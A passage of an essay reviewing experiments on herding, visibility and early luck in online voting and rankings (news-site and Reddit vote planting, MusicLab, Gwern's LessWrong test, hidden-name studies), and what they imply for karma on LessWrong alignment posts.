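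How a site orders its items can therefore determine whether which items succeed is predictable. *On the Optimality and Predictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence* (2015) argues this with a similar model. When the site orders products by quality, the best one eventually wins, even though buyers still influence each other. Ordering by popularity reinforces early choices too much. But a forum can't simply rank posts by quality, because it uses votes to find out which posts are good.

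Burghardt, Hogg and colleagues (2020), in *Origins of Algorithmic Instabilities in Crowdsourced Ranking*, measured some of these effects. They asked online workers to choose the better of two answers to questions such as how many dots were in a picture. Almost 600 people took part in each version of the experiment. People chose the top answer 52% of the time when it had no label and 59% of the time when it was labeled the most popular. The researchers assigned the order and the label at random, so the top answers were no better on average.

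The 59% figure would result if 18% of choices went to the top answer regardless of quality and the rest split evenly. A worse answer at the top would then win most choices, and so stay there, even if only 40% of people preferred it on its merits. Burghardt and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations, where popularity ranking reliably put the better answer first only if the quality gap was large enough. They think this may explain why chance mattered most for middling songs in MusicLab, an experimental music market. Chance might also affect the ranking of alignment posts that are close in quality, though the workers had to choose one of two answers and had little reason to care which was right.

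### Voting towards a target

Some LessWrong users respond to a high score by downvoting or withholding upvotes, whereas in the models so far a high score either attracts votes or has no effect on them. In a discussion under *LW Update 2018-07-01* (2018), one user described two comments that both deserve about 10 karma, one with 10 and the other with 18. The user might strong-downvote the second to bring it down to 10 and leave the first alone. Another user reported being more likely to downvote a mediocre post if its karma was high, and not bothering to upvote things that others had already upvoted.

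If everyone voted like this, with equal weights, a post's score would tend to settle near the median of the scores readers thought it deserved. Early luck would matter little, because a post whose score was too high would attract downvotes. One supporter of voting this way pointed out that the number of readers would also matter less.

When only some readers vote to move a post toward the score they think it deserves, they may slow its rise without stopping it. Suppose that out of every 100 readers, six upvote a post whatever its score, and four think it deserves 30 points, so they upvote it below 30 and downvote it above. If each vote is worth one point, the post gains 10 points per 100 readers until it reaches 30, and 2 points per 100 readers after that. If the four stop voting at 30 instead of downvoting, it gains 6 points per 100 readers from then on.

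In the discussion, an opponent of target voting objected that it makes a score depend on voting order. For instance, if two readers think a comment deserves 1 point and a third always upvotes, the comment gets 2 points when the third reader votes last and 1 when they vote first. The opponent also thought that votes should express opinions of a post, not of its score. They later changed their mind, partly because target voting could counteract what they called "visibility spirals".

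Target voting makes herding harder to detect. If half of voters follow the score and half correct it, an experiment could find no average effect even though every voter is reacting to the score. Target voters may also base their idea of a fair score on what similar posts received, which would preserve any bias in those scores. The discussion shows that some people voted this way in 2018, but a few comments aren't enough to estimate how common it was or is.

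### Telling herding, visibility and merit apart

Herding, visibility and merit should lead to different results when someone changes the score, the position or the audience.

| Observation | If herding dominates | If visibility dominates | If merit dominates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers add a vote at random but keep the post's position fixed | Later readers upvote more often | No change | No change |
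| The site hides scores and moves a random post up the page | Little change in final karma | More readers and more karma, but the same upvotes per reader | Little change, because interested readers find the post anyway |
| The site hides early scores but still ranks by them | Early luck fades | Early luck persists | There was little luck to remove |
| Separate audiences start with the same posts at zero | Different posts win | Different posts win | Mostly the same posts win |
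| Careful readers later judge posts without seeing karma or authors | Posts they rate equally have very different karma | Posts they rate equally have very different karma | Their ratings follow karma |

With target voting, an extra upvote would make later readers less likely to upvote, which is the reverse of the first result. To find out whether target voting was cancelling out herding, researchers would need to see how individuals voted at different scores, or compare posts that started below the score most readers thought they deserved with posts that started above it.

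On a live site, an extra vote usually changes both a post's score and its position, so final karma alone can't separate herding from visibility. Researchers also need to know how many people opened the post. If an extra early vote leads to 20% more later votes and 20% more readers, visibility can explain the whole increase. If the number of readers stays the same, the extra votes must have come from readers voting differently.

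## Experiments that add a vote or comment at random

If chance decides which posts get an extra early vote, those posts are no better on average than the others. When they then collect more votes, merit can't be the reason. Researchers have run experiments like this on several large public sites, and one LessWrong user ran a small version on LessWrong, with planted comments instead of votes.

### A planted vote on a news site

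*Social Influence Bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) describes an experiment that added votes to comments on a site where people share and comment on news stories. The researchers cannot name the site for legal reasons, according to MIT News, but it works much like Reddit. Users posted 101,281 comments over five months. The researchers upvoted a random 4,049 of these as soon as they appeared, downvoted another 1,942, and left the remaining 95,290 alone.

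A planted upvote made the first person to see a comment 32% more likely to upvote it. It also raised the comment's final rating by 25% on average and made the comment 30% more likely to reach a very high rating. The increase in upvoting could come from a small share of readers following the crowd. If 5 in 100 first viewers would have upvoted an untouched comment, then 6.6 in 100 upvoted one with a planted upvote. Readers didn't offset the extra upvotes by downvoting these comments more than others, so the small differences added up.

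Planted downvotes had no clear effect on final ratings. They attracted more downvotes but even more upvotes. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media*, a review of research on online behaviour, reports that the net effect was slightly positive and not statistically significant. Taylor, one of the experimenters, explained in the blog post *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* that some people had copied the negative rating while others had corrected it. The average effect was therefore close to zero even though people reacted in opposite ways, and target voting could produce the same result on LessWrong.

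The sociologist Duncan Watts told MIT News that he thought "friends" were making the corrections. If so, the corrections may protect well-known authors better than newcomers, who have few friends on the site. He also wondered whether the asymmetry came from a general habit of upvoting on the site. Where most votes are upvotes, anything that draws attention to a comment will tend to raise its score.

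Planted upvotes and downvotes both made people vote more. The team followed the same users over time to find out whether the planted votes also changed opinions. Taylor reports little sign that a planted upvote attracted a more positive group of voters, but the proportion of upvotes changed within groups of similar users. Opinion change was therefore at least part of the effect.

### Differences between topics and between sites

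The team found herding in comments on politics, business, and culture and society, but detected none in comments on economics, IT, general news or "fun". The economist Matthew Jackson asked whether the difference might depend on how subjective or emotional a topic is. Alignment posts could fall into either group, since a proof about decision theory is more like IT and an argument about pausing AI development is more like politics.

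The four topics without detectable herding may still have had some. The 4,049 comments with a planted upvote were spread over seven topics, an average of fewer than 600 each, and an effect that is clear in the full set can easily go undetected in a sample that small. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that technical readers are immune to herding.

The site did not sort comments by score, which matters more for LessWrong than the difference in topics. A planted vote changed a comment's displayed score but not its position on the page, so the extra votes could not have come from better placement. The experiment is therefore a good test of herding, but it does not measure the effect of the additional readers a vote can bring when a site ranks by karma.

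A LessWrong post, *Meta*, concluded that the bias would be more severe on sites that sort comments by popularity, as LessWrong did. That is right if LessWrong's readers respond to scores as the news site's readers did. But the news site's readers didn't vote inflated scores back down, while some LessWrong users say they downvote things whose karma they think is too high. If enough people do this, herding could be weaker on LessWrong, even though votes there also affect visibility.

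### Planted votes on Reddit

Reddit ranks posts partly by score. Glenski, Johnston and Weninger (2015), in *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces*, ran a program there from September 2013 to January 2014. Every two minutes, it picked the newest post on the site and assigned it an upvote, a downvote or no vote, with equal probability. It cast any assigned vote after a random delay of up to an hour. The researchers recorded each post's score four days later and removed their own vote before comparing the groups.

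Across 93,019 posts, a planted upvote raised the average final score by 11% and a planted downvote lowered it by 5%. A planted upvote left the median score at 2 points, while a downvote lowered it to 1. The gain in the average came mostly from posts that did well, as one would expect if an early upvote brings a post more readers, who then upvote it only if they like it.

A planted upvote also made a post 7.9% more likely to reach 1,000 points and 24.6% more likely to reach 2,000. Glenski and colleagues give no margin of error for the second figure, and very few posts score that high. If 1 in 500 untouched posts reached 2,000 points, that would be about 62 posts, compared with 77 in the group with planted upvotes, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in five. The 11% rise in the average has better support, because tests that compare the whole range of scores also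 found clear differences between the groups.

The researchers expected immediate votes to matter more than delayed ones, but the average effect was about the same whether the vote came at once or an hour later. This is some evidence against the idea that the first few minutes decide everything. But an hour is short compared with the time a successful LessWrong post stays near the top, so the result is little evidence about votes that arrive the next day.

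The effect also varied between communities. Among the 500 subreddits (Reddit's topic forums) with the most posts, a planted upvote had a significant effect in 22%, a planted downvote in 21.6%, and both in 5.4%. Some of the others probably had too few posts to detect an effect. Even so, an average over all of Reddit is a poor guide to any one subreddit, let alone to a smaller site with different norms.

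In *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, Glenski and Weninger (2016) thought that most of the gain for posts came from visibility. Because most votes on Reddit are upvotes, more readers usually mean more points. This is plausible, but the experiment measured scores, not readership, so herding could explain the gain equally well. They also warn that people who want to push an opinion have a strong incentive to buy or organize early votes. Carman, Koerber and colleagues (2018) studied that problem in *Manipulating Visibility of Political and Apolitical Threads on Reddit via Score Boosting*.

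### Planted votes on Reddit comments

During the same months, a second program added votes to new comments under posts that were quickly gaining popularity. The results were almost the opposite of those on the news site. An added upvote did not significantly raise the average score, but an added downvote lowered it by 37% and made a comment 47% less likely to reach 2,000 points.

| Experiment | Sample | Planted upvote | Planted downvote | Does score affect position? |
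|---|---|---|---|---|
| News site comments | 101,281 | +25% | No significant change | No |
| Reddit posts | 93,019 | +11% | −5% | Yes |
| Reddit comments | 96,486 | No significant change | −37% | Yes |

Visibility may explain why downvotes had different effects on the two sites. By default, Reddit showed only the top 200 comments under a post, so in a long thread a single downvote could hide a new comment from the people who might have corrected the vote. On the news site, the comment stayed where it was, so readers could still see it and correct an unfair downvote.

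Something similar could happen to a newcomer's post on LessWrong. It starts with 1 point from the author's own vote, and one normal downvote from a user with less than 1,000 karma brings it to 0. The ranking formula divides a post's points by a function of its age, so a post with 0 points ranks below every post with positive karma unless it gets bonus points for its topic. The same downvote would take a post by an author with 10,000 karma from 9 points to 8, which hardly affects its position.

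The comment experiment has a weakness, however. The program was supposed to assign comments to the three groups with equal probability, but 35,704 had a planted upvote, 31,830 a planted downvote, and only 28,952 neither. Chance would practically never produce such unequal groups. Perhaps comments dropped out of some groups more often than others, and if those were mostly comments that did badly, the averages are not fully comparable. The groups in the post experiment were as close in size as they should have been. (The 2016 paper's introduction gives the number of comments as 128,316, but this counts the ones with planted downvotes twice.)

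The percentages also can't be used to tell which site has the stronger effect. One extra vote is a larger fraction of a low score than of a high one, so the percentage depends on how many votes an item usually gets. In percentage terms, planted upvotes helped Reddit posts less than comments on the news site, which is the opposite of what would be expected if visibility added to herding.

### Whether larger boosts keep paying off

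van de Rijt, Kang and colleagues (2014), in *Field experiments of success-breeds-success dynamics*, gave random early success to people on four sites and followed what happened. The last column compares those who got the boost with those who didn't, leaving out the boost itself.

| Site | Sample | Random boost | Later success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kickstarter (crowdfunding) | 200 new projects | A donation | 2.49 donations against 1.11 |
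| Epinions (product reviews) | 305 new reviews | A "very helpful" rating | 14.9 positive ratings against 11.4 |
| Wikipedia | 521 highly productive editors | An award | More awards from other editors |
| Change.org (petitions) | 200 new petitions | 12 signatures | 2.32 signatures against 1.74 |

The petition result could be due to chance (p = 0.079), but the gap was clear on the other three sites. In *Success breeds success up to a point*, the sociologist Healy (2014) thought it important that all four sites try to reward quality by adding up many people's judgments, a method people tend to consider fair. LessWrong also tries to reward quality this way.

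The Epinions test is the closest to an early upvote on a good post. The researchers chose only reviews they considered very helpful, then rated a random subset. Two weeks later, those reviews had about 31% more positive ratings from other people. This suggests that luck can cause differences in ratings among good items, but it doesn't show whether a lucky start can put a bad review ahead of a good one.

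The other tests are less like voting. A donation brings a Kickstarter project closer to its goal, so later donors may reasonably think it more likely to succeed. An award can also change how its recipient behaves. An earlier paper, *Experimental Study of Informal Rewards in Peer Production*, found that random awards raised Wikipedia editors' median productivity by 60% compared with the control group, and the difference lasted throughout the 90 days of observation. Karma may encourage writers on LessWrong in the same way. If a well-received first post leads someone to write five more, early luck affects which ideas readers see later, even if it adds no votes to the first post.

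To find out whether larger boosts had larger effects, van de Rijt and colleagues ran a second test on Kickstarter. Some projects got nothing, some got 1% of their goal from one donor, and some got 4% from four donors. At least one other donor then gave to 32% of the projects that got nothing, 74% of those given one donor and 87% of those given four. The first donor made a large difference, but the difference between one donor and four was not statistically significant.

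The other three donors may have had some effect. The proportion of projects that attracted no further donors fell from 26% to 13%, and the study may have been too small to confirm this difference. The share of projects that attract another donor also can't exceed 100%, which limits how large an effect the measure can show. Still, the results suggest diminishing returns. The researchers concluded that cumulative advantage alone might not produce the extreme inequality often blamed on it.

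*Success-Breeds-Success in Collective Political Behavior* (van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues, 2016) repeated the petition test and found a much smaller effect. The researchers wrote 400 petitions about economic inequality in the United States and gave each one 5, 23, 41 or 59 starting signatures. Even 59 signatures were too few to put a petition on the site's list of popular petitions, so the added signatures could attract more only by influencing people who saw them.

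| Signatures at the start | Later signatures per petition |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.47 |
| 23 | 0.51 |
| 41 | 0.62 |
| 59 | 0.81 |

These averages leave out people who signed more than one of the petitions, one of whom signed 321. The rise is statistically significant only when these repeat signers are left out, and even then it took about 150 planted signatures to produce one extra signature. The petitions were unpopular to begin with, but all of them had at least five signatures, so the test couldn't measure the difference between some support and none, which was large on Kickstarter.

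On LessWrong, nearly every post starts with its author's vote, so readers rarely see one with no support. If each additional point impresses readers less than the last, a post that starts at 9 points won't impress them nine times as much as one that starts at 1. But the ranking formula counts every point equally, so a large early lead may raise a post's position more than it raises readers' opinion of the post.

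### Gwern's test on LessWrong

In *LW anchoring experiment*, Gwern tested whether the first comment on a LessWrong post could affect the post's karma. The idea came from an online chat in February 2012. One user had noticed that the first comment on many of the site's top posts said "upvoted", and suspected that such comments caused other people to upvote. Another replied that an exciting post might produce both the comment and the upvotes. A third said they sometimes wanted to upvote things because others had, but usually decided before reading the comments.

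Gwern created a second account and made some genuine comments and votes with it so that it would pass for an ordinary user's. Each time he published a post, he flipped a coin. On heads, he used the second account to post a comment that began with "Upvoted", and on tails, one that began with "Downvoted". He never actually cast the vote mentioned in the comment. He recorded the post's karma 30 days later. To get more data, he invited eight other frequent authors to take part, and those who agreed flipped a coin for their own posts and used the same account.

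Gwern followed "Upvoted" or "Downvoted" with a short reason from a fixed list, such as "thorough citation of claims" or "too many studies cited", as a compromise between giving no reason and giving a detailed one. A comment with no reason would have attracted downvotes and soon disappeared from view. Detailed reasons would have varied in quality, and a good criticism might have changed readers' minds on its merits.

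The experiment produced 17 posts with these scores:

| Planted comment | Karma after 30 days | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Upvoted" | 10, 19, 20, 22, 49, 50, 62, 120 | 44 | 35.5 |
| "Downvoted" | 9, 11, 11, 16, 19, 20, 23, 33, 45 | 21 | 19 |

The average in the first group is more than twice that in the second. If the comment caused all of that difference, its effect would be far larger than that of a real upvote on Reddit or the news site, which is a reason to suspect that much of the difference was due to chance.

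The post with 120 karma, by Yvain (Scott Alexander's username), accounts for a large part of the difference between the groups. Without it, the first group's mean falls to 33 and its median to 22, 3 points above the other group's median. If the coin had come up tails for that post, which was just as likely, the two means would have been 33 and 31.

A rank test limits the influence of such outliers because it uses only the order of the scores, not the size of the gaps between them. With eight posts in one group and nine in the other, there are 72 ways to pair a post from each. The post with the "Upvoted" comment had more karma in 53 of these pairs, counting ties as half. If the comments had no effect, the expected number would be 36, and a difference at least as large as the one observed would occur about 11% of the time (p = 0.11). Without the outlier, p = 0.20. Neither result is significant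 at the usual 5% level.

Gwern also tried a Poisson model, which is often used for counts, and got a p-value below 0.0000000000000002, or about 0.000002 without the outlier. These p-values depend on the assumption that posts in the same group differ only as much as random, independent votes would make them differ. If that were true, nearly all of the eight posts in the first group, which has a mean of 44, would have between about 31 and 57 karma, but only two do.

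Scores on real posts vary much more than the Poisson model assumes, because some posts have better arguments, more popular subjects or better-known authors. The model in effect treats the 539 points of karma as 539 independent pieces of evidence, although there were only 17 coin flips. A standard correction widens the margin of error to match the actual spread of the scores. It raises the p-value to about 0.06 for all 17 posts and 0.13 without the outlier, much closer to the rank test's result.

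Gwern argued that the results were still some evidence of an effect, and that failing to reach p < 0.05 means little because, with so few posts, a comment would need an implausibly large influence to reach it. The second point is right. Given how much these scores vary, the two means would have to differ by about 30 points, which is more than the second group's whole average. The experiment therefore doesn't show that there is no effect. But if any real effect is probably small, most of the observed 23-point gap is probably noise. Gwern concluded that there may or may not be an effect.

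Gwern had planned to continue for a year but stopped by September 2012, because he had lost interest and the work of keeping the second account believable was putting him off posting. Stopping early can bias an experiment if the researcher does it because the results look favourable. Nothing in Gwern's write-up suggests that he did this, though he could see the scores as they came in. The more certain problem is that the sample stayed very small.

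The experiment also had problems that a larger sample would not have solved. Every post got one of the two comments, so the experiment could not show whether "Upvoted" raised karma or "Downvoted" lowered it. Gwern estimated that the negative comments ended at about −6 on average and the positive ones at about 0, so fewer people may have seen the negative ones. A comment is also a different signal from a vote, because people must open the post to read a comment and may already have decided how to vote.

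A randomized test of actual votes on LessWrong would need many more posts. If karma varied as much as it did in Gwern's data, about 290 posts would give an 80% chance of detecting a 25% effect, the size found on the news site. Detecting an 11% effect, as on Reddit, would require about 1,300. At four posts a day, the first test would take about ten weeks and the second about eleven months.

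## Experiments that run the same audience in parallel

A planted vote shows how much a little early luck adds to the average item's score, but not whether it changes which items win. A 25% boost to the week's second-best post would put it first if the top two posts would otherwise get 100 and 90 points, but not if they would get 300 and 100. To find out how often luck decides the winner, researchers would have to rerun history with the same items and the same kind of audience. They can come close by randomly dividing people into separate groups, or "worlds", where each person sees only the choices of others in the same world.

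### MusicLab

*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes two such experiments on a website called MusicLab. Visitors saw a list of 48 songs by unknown bands and could pick a song, listen to it, rate it, and then download it for free. Most of the 14,341 participants were American, and most were under 25. In each experiment, about 1,400 people saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest joined one of eight worlds of about 700 people each, where they also saw how many people in their world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads.

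Quality here means only a song's popularity in the group that saw no download counts, where people chose independently. That popularity depends on that audience's tastes.

The first experiment showed the songs in a grid and shuffled their order for each person, so a high download count did not give a song a better place on the screen. The second listed them in a single column with the most downloaded at the top, much as LessWrong's ranking favours posts with more karma.

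The researchers measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every song gets the same number of downloads and approaches 1 if one song gets them all. They measured unpredictability as the average difference between a song's share of downloads in one world and its share in another. Since two groups will differ a little by chance even if nobody copies anyone, they also split the independent group into random halves 1,000 times and measured how much the halves differed. Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, list the results:

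| Experiment | Inequality, no counts | Inequality, with counts | Unpredictability, no counts | Unpredictability, with counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (shuffled order) | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.005 | 0.008 |
| 2 (sorted by downloads) | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.004 | 0.0127 |

In the second experiment, the average song got about 21 downloads per world. A song's totals in two worlds typically differed by about 13 downloads, compared with about 4 if nobody had seen any counts.

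Download counts made success more unequal and less predictable in both experiments, but the effect was about three times as large when the list was also sorted. Sorting may not explain all of that difference. The second experiment also used a single column that required scrolling, and its participants were 74% female, compared with 36% in the first. Salganik and colleagues doubted that the change in recruitment mattered much.

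The best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. In seven of the eight worlds of the second experiment, song 25 came first and song 31 was not particularly popular. In the remaining world, people downloaded song 31 more often than song 25. van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, checked whether song 31 lost this lead as more people arrived, and found that it was still ahead among the second half of downloads. He could not tell whether this was a real effect or noise.

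Salganik and colleagues expected success to be more unequal and more unpredictable with more songs, and less unequal but more unpredictable if the songs were closer in quality. A forum has far more posts than the 48 songs in their experiment, and many posts are probably close in quality, so both predictions suggest that luck would matter more on a forum.

### Choosing a song and liking it

A download count could lead people to try a song, or it could make them like the song more once they heard it. Krumme and colleagues reanalyzed the MusicLab data to separate these two effects and concluded that the counts affected only what people tried.

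Part of their evidence is weak. They found almost no relationship between how often people clicked on a song and how often those who heard it downloaded it, but these people saw no counts, so the result can't show how counts affect anyone's judgment. The totals that Salganik and colleagues published are more useful. In the first experiment, people downloaded 30% of the songs they played if they saw counts and 29% if they didn't. In the second, the figures were 40% and 39%. Seeing counts could still have made people slightly keener on popular songs and less keen on the others, which these averages would hide, but there is no sign of a large effect.

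Krumme and colleagues also built a model in which download counts influence only which songs people choose to play. It works like a Pólya urn whose starting balls represent the attractiveness of the songs' titles. The titles had as much weight as 900 downloads shared among the songs in the first experiment, but only 200 in the second. Each world ended with about 1,000 downloads, so by then the counts had about the same weight as the titles in the first experiment and five times as much in the second. The model came close to the real inequality and unpredictability in both experiments.

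In the single column, people were also more likely to play songs near the top, as well as the last one. MIT News reported that the order of the songs may have contributed as much to the unpredictability as the download counts did. That could apply only to the second experiment, since the first didn't give popular songs better positions.

If LessWrong readers behave like this, early karma mostly affects whether they open a post. Getting more people to read a neglected good post would then be enough to correct its score.

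### Reversing the chart

In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) tested whether a song could recover from false information about its popularity, using 12,207 participants. In two of the worlds, they let people choose normally for a while and then reversed the chart by swapping download counts. The most popular song swapped with the least popular, the second with the 47th, and so on. They then added new downloads to the false counts as usual.

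For most songs, the false popularity became at least partly real, though the very best songs recovered from the reversed chart in the long run. People in these worlds also downloaded fewer songs, probably because the chart led them to songs they didn't like. A misleading ranking can hurt the audience as well as the neglected authors. On a forum, some newcomers might read two or three overrated posts and never come back to help correct the scores.

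van de Rijt reanalysed the data by following each pair of songs that had swapped places. In 20 of the 24 pairs, the swap had put the worse song ahead, and in every one of these the worse song's lead then shrank. For most pairs, people downloaded the better song more often after the swap, even though the chart showed it as less popular.

But the recovery was incomplete when the experiment ended. Among the second half of participants after the swap, the best song beat the worst by 99 downloads to 58 in one world, but only by 75 to 74 in the other. These two songs were the furthest apart before the swap, so a near tie is a poor result for the better one. However, the better song was at the bottom of a long list, and people had to scroll to find it.

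### When crowds correct themselves

van de Rijt argues that most false leads correct themselves. Suppose 95% of the first people to choose between two options pick the worse one. If 55% of the next group also pick it, the lead has helped it, but its share of all choices falls. Later people then see a smaller lead, which influences them less, and the share falls further. The worse option can keep its lead only if new people choose it at least as often as its current share.

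He found that influence was rarely that strong in earlier experiments. In the psychologist Solomon Asch's studies, people judged which of three lines matched another after hearing several actors give the same wrong answer. They repeated that answer 37% of the time, but only 9% of the time if one person had answered correctly. In a wine tasting, people heard that earlier tasters preferred a wine spoiled with vinegar to an ordinary one. Only 17% of them agreed.

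MusicLab showed a similar trend. Van de Rijt split each world's downloads into an earlier and a later half and correlated the ranking of songs in each half with their ranking by quality. Because even independent choices are noisy and wouldn't match the quality ranking perfectly, he also calculated the correlation that groups of the same size would reach without any influence.

| Experiment | Earlier half, average | Later half, average | Later half without influence |
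|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (shuffled order) | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| 2 (sorted by downloads) | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

He describes the correction as nearly complete in both experiments. That is right for the first, but a noticeable gap remained in the second, which is the one that resembles a forum.

Salganik and colleagues had drawn nearly the opposite conclusion from the same data. Their measure of unpredictability had levelled off, so they thought more participants would not have changed the results much. The two findings are compatible because one is about a song's share of downloads and the other is about its rank. If a song gets 10% of downloads in one world and 4% in another but comes first in both, its share is unpredictable and its rank is not. When Krumme and colleagues simulated the second experiment with 40 times as many plays, unpredictability fell only from about 0.012 to 0.0083,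 while inequality rose to 0.69. An author would probably care about both share and rank, because a post that comes first with 60 points instead of 300 has the same rank but far fewer readers.

To see whether a false lead would disappear entirely, van de Rijt ran a longer experiment with paid online workers. They answered seven questions with two options each, such as which of two artworks they preferred. In a group who couldn't see others' choices, 31% to 41% chose the less popular option. He showed another group of about 3,500 people a false lead for that option, of around 120 choices to 8. The first hundred people chose it about half the time, and later ones less often. By the end, the option the first group preferred was ahead on all seven questions.

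A rough calculation from these figures suggests that the better option typically needed about 600 new choices to take the lead. Few LessWrong posts get that many votes, but a typical false lead there would also be much smaller. If people respond only to proportions, a lead of 12 choices to 1 would take about 60 new choices to overturn.

The result changed when popularity also determined what people saw. In a further test, the computer picked two earlier choices at random. If they matched, it automatically recorded another choice of that option. If they differed, a person who could see the counts chose between the options. With 93% of earlier choices going to the worse option, both picks would favour it 86% of the time, so it kept gaining without anyone preferring it.

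This time, the worse option locked in on two of the seven questions, one about elections and one about environmental ideas. On these, 54% and 55% of the people who were offered both options chose the worse one, compared with 40% and 31% of people who saw no counts. The automatic choices maintained a large visible lead, which continued to influence people. On the other five questions, most people who had a choice still preferred the better option. The two cases of lock-in fit the models' prediction that visibility and herding together can make early luck last. But LessWrong's ranking is much milder than this test, because readers can scroll down or follow a link to a post with little karma.

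### Parallel worlds with political opinions

Macy and colleagues (2019) ran parallel worlds with opinions, which are closer to what people argue about on an alignment forum than tastes in songs and artworks are. Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The marginal majority effect*, describe the experiment and reanalyse its data. American participants said whether they were Democrats or Republicans and then whether they agreed with 20 statements on social issues. Participants in eight worlds of about 230 people learned which party's supporters in their world had so far agreed more often with each statement. Those in two control worlds learned nothing about other people's answers.

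On 19 of the 20 statements, the party more likely to agree when people answered on their own ended up less likely to agree in at least one world. A position that Democrats were initially more likely to support could become a Republican one, depending on who happened to answer first.

The figure of 19 out of 20 is weaker evidence of influence than it seems, because some reversals would happen by chance. If the parties really differed by 5 percentage points and each world had equal numbers from both, at least one of eight worlds would show the wrong order about 87% of the time without any influence. The size of people's reactions is better evidence. The gap between Democrats' and Republicans' agreement shifted by 13 to 70 points depending on which party appeared to support a statement more.

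The design also made influence unusually strong. Participants saw which party was ahead but not by how much, so a lead of one percentage point looked the same as a lead of fifty. The information was also about their own political side, and Salganik and colleagues had noted that people may be influenced more by "people like them". The counts in MusicLab were anonymous. Karma is anonymous too, but readers can see commenters' names and may know which commenters share their general view of AI risk.

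Gelastopoulos and colleagues use the effect of a narrow lead to explain why some experiments produce lock-in and others don't. Suppose that when two options are equally popular, people choose the worse one 45% of the time and the better one 55%, a difference of 10 points, and that an option's chance of being chosen jumps by 20 points when it goes from just behind to just ahead. Once the worse option is slightly ahead, people choose it about 55% of the time, so its lead grows. It has at least a 13% chance of staying ahead permanently. Lock-in is always possible when the jump is larger than the difference in appeal.

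They checked this against 57 questions from three experiments, including those by van de Rijt and by Macy and colleagues. The jump was larger than the difference in appeal on 29 questions, and on 28 of those the less appealing option finished ahead in at least one world. This happened on only 5 of the 26 questions where the jump was smaller. The other two questions lacked the necessary data. The main analysis used the same answers to estimate the jump and to identify lock-in, so it explains these results better than it predicts new ones.

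The third experiment used 30 trivia questions with correct answers, about visual puzzles, art and geometry. On 13 of them, the answer that fewer people chose on their own finished ahead in at least one world. Each world had only 100 people, so some of these leads might have disappeared if more had taken part. The less popular answer was sometimes the correct one. Still, the jump was especially clear on the geometry questions, so groups can follow a narrow majority even when a question has a correct answer.

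LessWrong's agreement votes give readers a similar signal. Readers can tell from a comment's agreement score of +1 or −1 which side is ahead, although two voters could account for the difference between those two scores. Karma has no such obvious dividing line for posts, since most are above zero, but a ranked list can create one when a single point decides which of two posts appears higher.

### How far the results apply to alignment posts

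MusicLab's finding about which songs people try is probably the one that applies best to LessWrong. Nobody can read everything on the site, just as few MusicLab participants could listen to all 48 songs, and half the participants played only one. Both audiences need some way to choose, and a visible count is an easy one.

The finding that people then judge for themselves is less likely to carry over. A listener knows within a minute or two whether she likes a song, and she can't be wrong about that. But someone who reads a long post about whether training will give an AI system hidden goals may finish it unsure whether the argument works. In that case, seeing 150 points beside the title could affect her vote as well as her decision to read. Experiments where people have clear preferences therefore probably underestimate herding on difficult posts. Voting on short posts with a proof or result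 that readers can check should be closer to what happened with songs.

MusicLab participants could not discuss the songs, and the researchers thought this had weakened social influence. On LessWrong, where readers can discuss posts, a good critical comment can correct early voters' mistakes, but one that is confident and wrong can put off many readers.

LessWrong's readers also come back, whereas MusicLab's participants took part only once. Regular readers may learn that high karma on certain topics is a poor guide, or return to a post after a later one cites it. They also remember authors. A lucky first post can bring its author followers and a stronger vote, which help the second post, so luck may last longer for a writer than for a single post. None of these experiments could detect this effect, because they treated each song or question separately.

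Early misjudgments are harder to correct on a forum because posts stay visible for less time. All 48 songs stayed on the list until the end of the experiment, so a neglected one could keep gaining popularity. Most LessWrong posts drop out of view within days, perhaps before a neglected one could recover.

In these experiments, "better" only means preferred by readers who judge independently, so even a forum that corrected itself perfectly would only match those independent judgments. If most readers share a mistaken assumption about alignment, parallel copies of LessWrong could all favour the same wrong post, so agreement between them would rule out luck without showing that the post was right.

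LessWrong could run a version of this test by randomly dividing readers into two halves, showing each half only its own votes and ranking posts for it by those votes. A post with 40 voters would have only about 20 in each half, so comparing the votes on one post would reveal little, but a few hundred posts could show how often the two halves chose different favourites. The halves would also need separate comment threads, at least for the first few days, because a comment calling a post overrated would otherwise carry one half's opinion into the other.

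## Experiments that hide the author's name

MusicLab used unknown bands, so it couldn't show how a reputation affects what people think of new work. Authors on LessWrong often have one, and readers see their names beside their posts. To measure how much a post's reception depends on its author's name, researchers need to show the same text to some people with the name and to others without it.

### Hidden names on a news site

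Taylor, Muchnik and colleagues (2023) describe such an experiment on a social news site in *Identity effects in social media*. The team included the three researchers who had planted votes on news comments. For 22 months, the site hid the commenter's username on a random 5% of the comments each viewer saw. The data cover 346,559 comments, written by 3,725 people and seen about 12.5 million times by 6,415 viewers. The site listed comments by time, so votes did not change their position.

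Showing the author's name raised the chance of an upvote by about 5% and the chance of a reply by about 7%, with no clear effect on downvotes. The average comment got 1.54 upvotes from 36 views, so a 5% increase is less than a tenth of an upvote per comment. Given the margin of error, the true increase in upvotes could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 9%.

The average effect was small, but the effects on some users were larger. In *New Working Paper* (2014), an early summary of the experiment, Taylor reported that showing names raised some users' ratings and lowered others'. Among the 149 most active commenters, showing the name significantly changed the number of upvotes for 28, compared with about seven expected by chance.

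People whose comments had scored well over the previous three days gained most from having their names shown, but they also did better than others when their names were hidden. The table shows how much the chance of a vote changed, in percentage points per view, for the same rise in a commenter's recent average score.

| Type of vote | Change with names hidden | Further change with names shown | Names' share of the total |
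|---|---|---|---|
| Upvote | +0.424 | +0.163 | 28% |
| Downvote | −0.129 | −0.199 | 61% |

About 72% of the extra upvotes that went to well-regarded commenters did not depend on their names. Names mattered more for downvotes, accounting for most of the protection these commenters had.

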